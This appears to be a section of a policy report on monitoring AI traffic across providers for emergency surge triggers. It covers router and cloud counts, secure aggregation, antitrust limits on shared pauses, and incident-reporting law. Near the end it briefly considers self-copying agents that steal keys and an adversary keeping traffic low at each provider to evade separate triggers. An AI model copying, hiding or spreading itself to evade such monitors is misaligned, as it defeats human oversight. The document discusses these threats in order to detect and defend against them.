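
| Organisation | What it can count | How quickly | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router | Requests, tokens and tool calls for every model it offers | Seconds | Customers who go straight to a provider |
| Cloud company | Tokens for models it hosts, and chip use on machines it rents out | Seconds to minutes | Other companies' data centres, and what rented machines are doing |
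| Internet-traffic company | Connections to AI services, and agents' visits to websites | Minutes | Tokens, private network links and work that never touches the web |
| National statistics office | A country's total tokens | Weeks to months | Short surges, and anything companies don't report |

None of these providers can properly count AI companies' internal use. A cloud company may own the machines, but it would see only that the chips were busy. Use of open-weight models on private hardware is almost as hard to count. An internet-traffic company such as Cloudflare might notice agents running on these models when they visit websites, but it couldn't reliably tell which model was behind a visit.

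Routers have the most detailed view of traffic across providers. SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies, reports that OpenRouter connects customers to around 70 providers and monitors thousands of API endpoints in real time, so it can steer agents away from failing ones. In mid-2026, OpenRouter expected to handle about 28 trillion tokens a week, which it estimated was roughly 1% of world use.

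That share is hard to reconcile with other figures. If 28 trillion tokens a week were 1%, the world would have used about 400 trillion a day, but China alone reported more than 500 trillion a day in June. *OpenRouter Now Processes More Than a Quadrillion Tokens a Year* (2026), by Menlo Ventures, an OpenRouter investor, puts OpenRouter's volume at 15–30% of Google's. OpenRouter's volume is 15% of Google's API figure for May, but only 4% of the larger total that includes Google's own products.

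China's national figure is the broadest of these counts, but it is updated so slowly that several emergencies could begin and end between updates. In March 2026, Zhu's *China's Daily Token Usage Jumps 40% in Three Months* reported an announcement by the head of the National Data Administration that daily use had passed 140 trillion tokens that month. TechNode's *China's daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) gave the June figure in late August. On 7 November, People's Daily Online's *日均词元调用量增长超千倍 我国智能经济增长态势强劲* (2026) was still using the March figure. Ten days later, Yicai's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿* (2026) presented the June level as the latest data.

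The jump from 140 trillion to 500 trillion in about three months is also suspiciously large, given that the count grew 40% in the previous three months. Outsiders can't tell whether use rose that fast or the officials started counting more companies.

China may get a faster count for commercial reasons. Shijie Wang's *The PRC’s Token Economy Takes Shape* (2026) describes how officials defined tokens as "settlement units" that companies can measure, price and trade, though official standards were still under discussion in June. By December, according to Xinhua's *생산·유통·응용까지...작은 토큰으로 여는 거대한 AI 생태계* (2026), Guangdong province and the city of Hefei had built platforms that match computing supply with demand across companies under common metering rules. These platforms are meant to balance the market, but they could probably also report a sudden rise within minutes.

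### Why the published figures can't be added

Suppose provider A reports 20 billion tokens a minute, provider B reports 141 trillion a week, and a router reports 30 trillion a week. The weekly figures convert to 14 billion a minute for B and 3 billion for the router, so the total appears to be 37 billion tokens a minute.

But A's figure is for its busiest minute, and its average is 16 billion. B's figure includes cached text, which A leaves out. If 60% of B's tokens are cached, 5.6 billion remain. B's software also splits the same text into 20% more tokens than A's does, so in A's units B handles about 4.7 billion. The router's 3 billion are already included in the other two counts. The true total is about 20.7 billion, and simple addition overstated it by almost 80%.

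A trigger detects changes, so a counting error does little harm while it stays constant but causes problems when it shifts. For example, a surge that came through the router would count twice, and if B changed how it splits text, the total would change even though nobody's behaviour had.

Two rules would prevent most of these problems. Only the company whose machines run the model should count a request, and every company should report the same measure over the same minute. Tool calls are a better measure than tokens because a tool call is roughly the same thing everywhere. Alternatively, each provider could report how many standard deviations its traffic is above its own forecast, which would remove the need for a common unit.

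### Adding without revealing

Providers are unlikely to show one another their live traffic, but secure aggregation lets them compute a total without doing so. Each provider splits its count into random pieces, called shares, and sends each share to a different server. Nobody can work out a provider's count from one share, but combining all the providers' shares gives the total.

Suppose providers A, B and C are handling 3,200, 1,500 and 800 tool calls a second. They agree to keep only the last four digits of any sum. A picks two random numbers from 0 to 9,999, here 7,415 and 1,268. It then chooses the third share, 4,517, so that all three add up to 13,200, whose last four digits are A's count. B and C do the same:

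| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Last four digits of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider A | 7,415 | 1,268 | 4,517 | 3,200 |
| Provider B | 2,906 | 8,850 | 9,744 | 1,500 |
| Provider C | 6,033 | 4,471 | 296 | 800 |
| Total the server publishes | 6,354 | 4,589 | 4,557 | 5,500 |

Each server adds the three shares it received and publishes the last four digits of the result. The three published totals add up to 15,500, whose last four digits give the correct sum of 5,500 tool calls a second. A real system would keep many more digits so that the total could never overflow.

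The share on server 1 reveals nothing about A's count, because 7,415 is a random number that A could have picked whatever its count was. Adding the share on server 2 doesn't help, since the missing third share could be anything. Anyone with the shares from all three servers could reconstruct every count, so a different independent organisation should run each server, perhaps a regulator, a university and an audit firm. The arithmetic is so simple that calculating a new total every minute would take almost no computing power.

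The method can't hide what the total reveals. With two participants, each can subtract its own count from the total and learn the other's exactly. With three, any two can work out the third's by pooling their counts. If one provider is much larger than the rest, the total is a fair estimate of its traffic. A similar leak occurs if B's meter fails and the servers carry on without it, because the fall in the total shows roughly how much traffic B had. The servers could prevent this by publishing nothing when a count is missing, but then one broken meter would switch off the shared trigger.

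Secure aggregation also can't detect a false count. If B sent shares that added up to 500 instead of 1,500, they would look just as random. Cryptographic proofs can show that a hidden number is within an allowed range, but not that it is true. To check that, an auditor has to compare the submitted counts with something hard to fake, such as B's billing records. B could commit to each count by publishing a fingerprint of the count mixed with a secret random value, which would stop B from changing the number later.

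Random audits would probably miss an occasional lie. If a provider falsified one hour in a year and the auditor checked 1,000 minutes at random, the chance of catching it would be about 11%. The auditor should concentrate on the minutes around any surge or safety incident, when a provider would have the most reason to lie.

### Competition law

Live traffic data shows how well a rival's launch is going, so competition authorities could object to companies sharing it. For years, US companies relied on a 1996 government statement on health care that described when the authorities would normally not challenge exchanges of price and cost data. A third party had to collect the data, which had to be more than three months old. At least five companies had to contribute to each statistic, and none could supply more than 25% of it.

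The three-provider example meets only the first of those conditions. Its data are a minute old, and provider A supplies 58% of the total. Missing the conditions didn't make an exchange illegal, but it removed the reassurance. The authorities withdrew the statement in 2023 and are now rewriting their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), several antitrust experts asked for such safe harbours to return. One wanted clearer rules on data that companies share through a common third party, as they would with secure aggregation.

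Others want protection for safety work in particular. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked for safe harbours covering cooperation on AI safety and cybersecurity. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, in its *a16z Response to the FTC DOJ Request for Comment* (2026), would protect the sharing of information about AI misuse, but says that sharing forward-looking plans for output should remain "highly suspect". Traffic forecasts and launch calendars come close to being such plans, which is another reason for providers to share only how far they are above their own forecasts.

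Agreeing to pause together is legally riskier than sharing counts. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) describes a case that paying subscribers brought against the four companies on 18 September. They allege that the companies' leaders made an unlawful agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. The subscribers don't object to a company slowing down on its own. By their argument, a shared alarm that leaves each provider to decide for itself would be much safer than a promise that all of them will stop.

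In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked experts whether rivals who coordinate a slowdown for safety need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would help. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Department of Justice tells a company in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan. One expert, citing a Supreme Court decision, doubted that the authorities may weigh safety against lost competition. Another suggested leaving safety to a standard-setting organisation.

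The question was about slowing the release of new capabilities, so the answers don't settle whether rivals may agree to an hour's pause in an emergency. An hour's pause would restrict supply far less than a slowdown lasting months, but competitors would still be agreeing to withhold service. The providers should therefore ask for a review letter before they need to pause.

Providers shouldn't count on an antitrust exemption. In *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, Gold (2026) reports an attempt in Congress to create one, but the administration sees the companies' request as a way to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

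### Rival states

A total for the US and China would have the two-participant problem. If each government knows its own country's traffic, it can subtract that from the total to learn the other's, however carefully the servers hide individual companies' counts. The two sides could instead use a more complex calculation that reveals only whether the total has crossed a threshold, so each would learn very little on a normal day.

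The two governments would still have to trust each other's figures. A government might leave out military use, or exaggerate its country's traffic for prestige, and neither is likely to let the other's auditors read its companies' billing records. Moonshot and DeepSeek didn't tell their customers that Claude was answering, so companies like these are unlikely to report relayed requests to a foreign body. Exchanging warnings about specific faults or attacks looks more realistic than exchanging totals, because the other side can check a warning against its own records.

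### What the law makes providers report

No current rule in the EU, California or New York appears to require regular counts of tokens, agent sessions or tool calls. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and it lists the number of registered users as one factor in deciding whether a model poses a systemic risk. The Digital Services Act, a separate EU law, requires online platforms and search engines to publish their average monthly users in the EU every six months. OpenAI publishes this figure for ChatGPT's search feature, but the number of users is a poor guide to how many agents are running.

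California's SB 53 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must also send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state, normally every three months. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours for incident reports.

These deadlines start only after a company has recognised an incident, so the reports can't help anyone detect one from a surge. The European Commission can demand further information from a developer and could ask for traffic logs during an investigation, but a live feed would need new rules. California's quarterly summaries would be the natural place to start because they already cover internal use, the part of the total that outsiders find hardest to see.

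### A shared trigger or separate ones

Whether a shared total detects an emergency sooner depends on how the extra traffic is spread. Take four providers, each with as much traffic as Google's API, and 5,300 busy agents, enough to add 10% at one of them. Assume again that a standard deviation is 5% of a provider's traffic, and use the strictest cumulative sum from the earlier table, with h = 14.3:

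| Where the agents run | Separate triggers | One trigger on the total |
|---|---|---|
| All at one provider | About 10 minutes | About 29 minutes |
| Spread evenly over four | About an hour and a half until the first trip | About 29 minutes |

The agents add 2.5% to the combined traffic wherever they run. If the four forecasts' errors are independent, they partly cancel, and one standard deviation is 2.5% of the combined traffic, compared with 5% for a single provider. The rise at the shared trigger is therefore always 1 standard deviation. When all the agents use one provider, the rise there is 2 standard deviations, and that provider's own trigger trips much sooner than the shared one. When they spread out evenly, the rise at each provider is only half a standard deviation. The allowance k = 0.5 cancels this rise completely, so a provider's trigger trips only when chance pushes its sum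 high enough. That would take about four hours on average for any one provider, and about an hour and a half for the first of the four.

The shared total works less well if the forecasts tend to be wrong at the same time, as they would be after a holiday or a big news story. With a correlation of 0.3 between any two providers' errors, the standard deviation of the total rises to 3.4%, and the shared trigger takes about an hour. Adding more providers of the same size wouldn't help much, because the standard deviation would never fall below 2.7%.

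A surge at a small provider can barely change the combined total. If three providers each had as much traffic as Google and a fourth had a tenth as much, a doubling of the fourth's traffic would raise the total by only 3.2%, but it would immediately trip a trigger based on that provider's own traffic.

When one provider pauses and its customers move to the others, each of the others sees a jump in traffic, but total demand stays about the same. With a shared count of distinct tasks, the remaining providers could also recognise this overflow and avoid pausing too.

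A shared trigger is most useful against an adversary that deliberately keeps its traffic low at each provider. Self-copying agents might also spread their traffic this way without planning to, because the keys they steal belong to different companies. A shared total is less useful for a faulty agent program that runs on several providers' models, because the first provider to identify the fault can warn the others with one message, without revealing anyone's traffic.

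Each provider's own trigger should control any automatic freeze there, and the shared total should serve as an extra alarm. A rise in the total doesn't show which provider should act, because the agents behind it might be at one provider or at all of them. When the shared alarm sounds, each provider should run its quick checks on its own traffic and decide for itself what to restrict.
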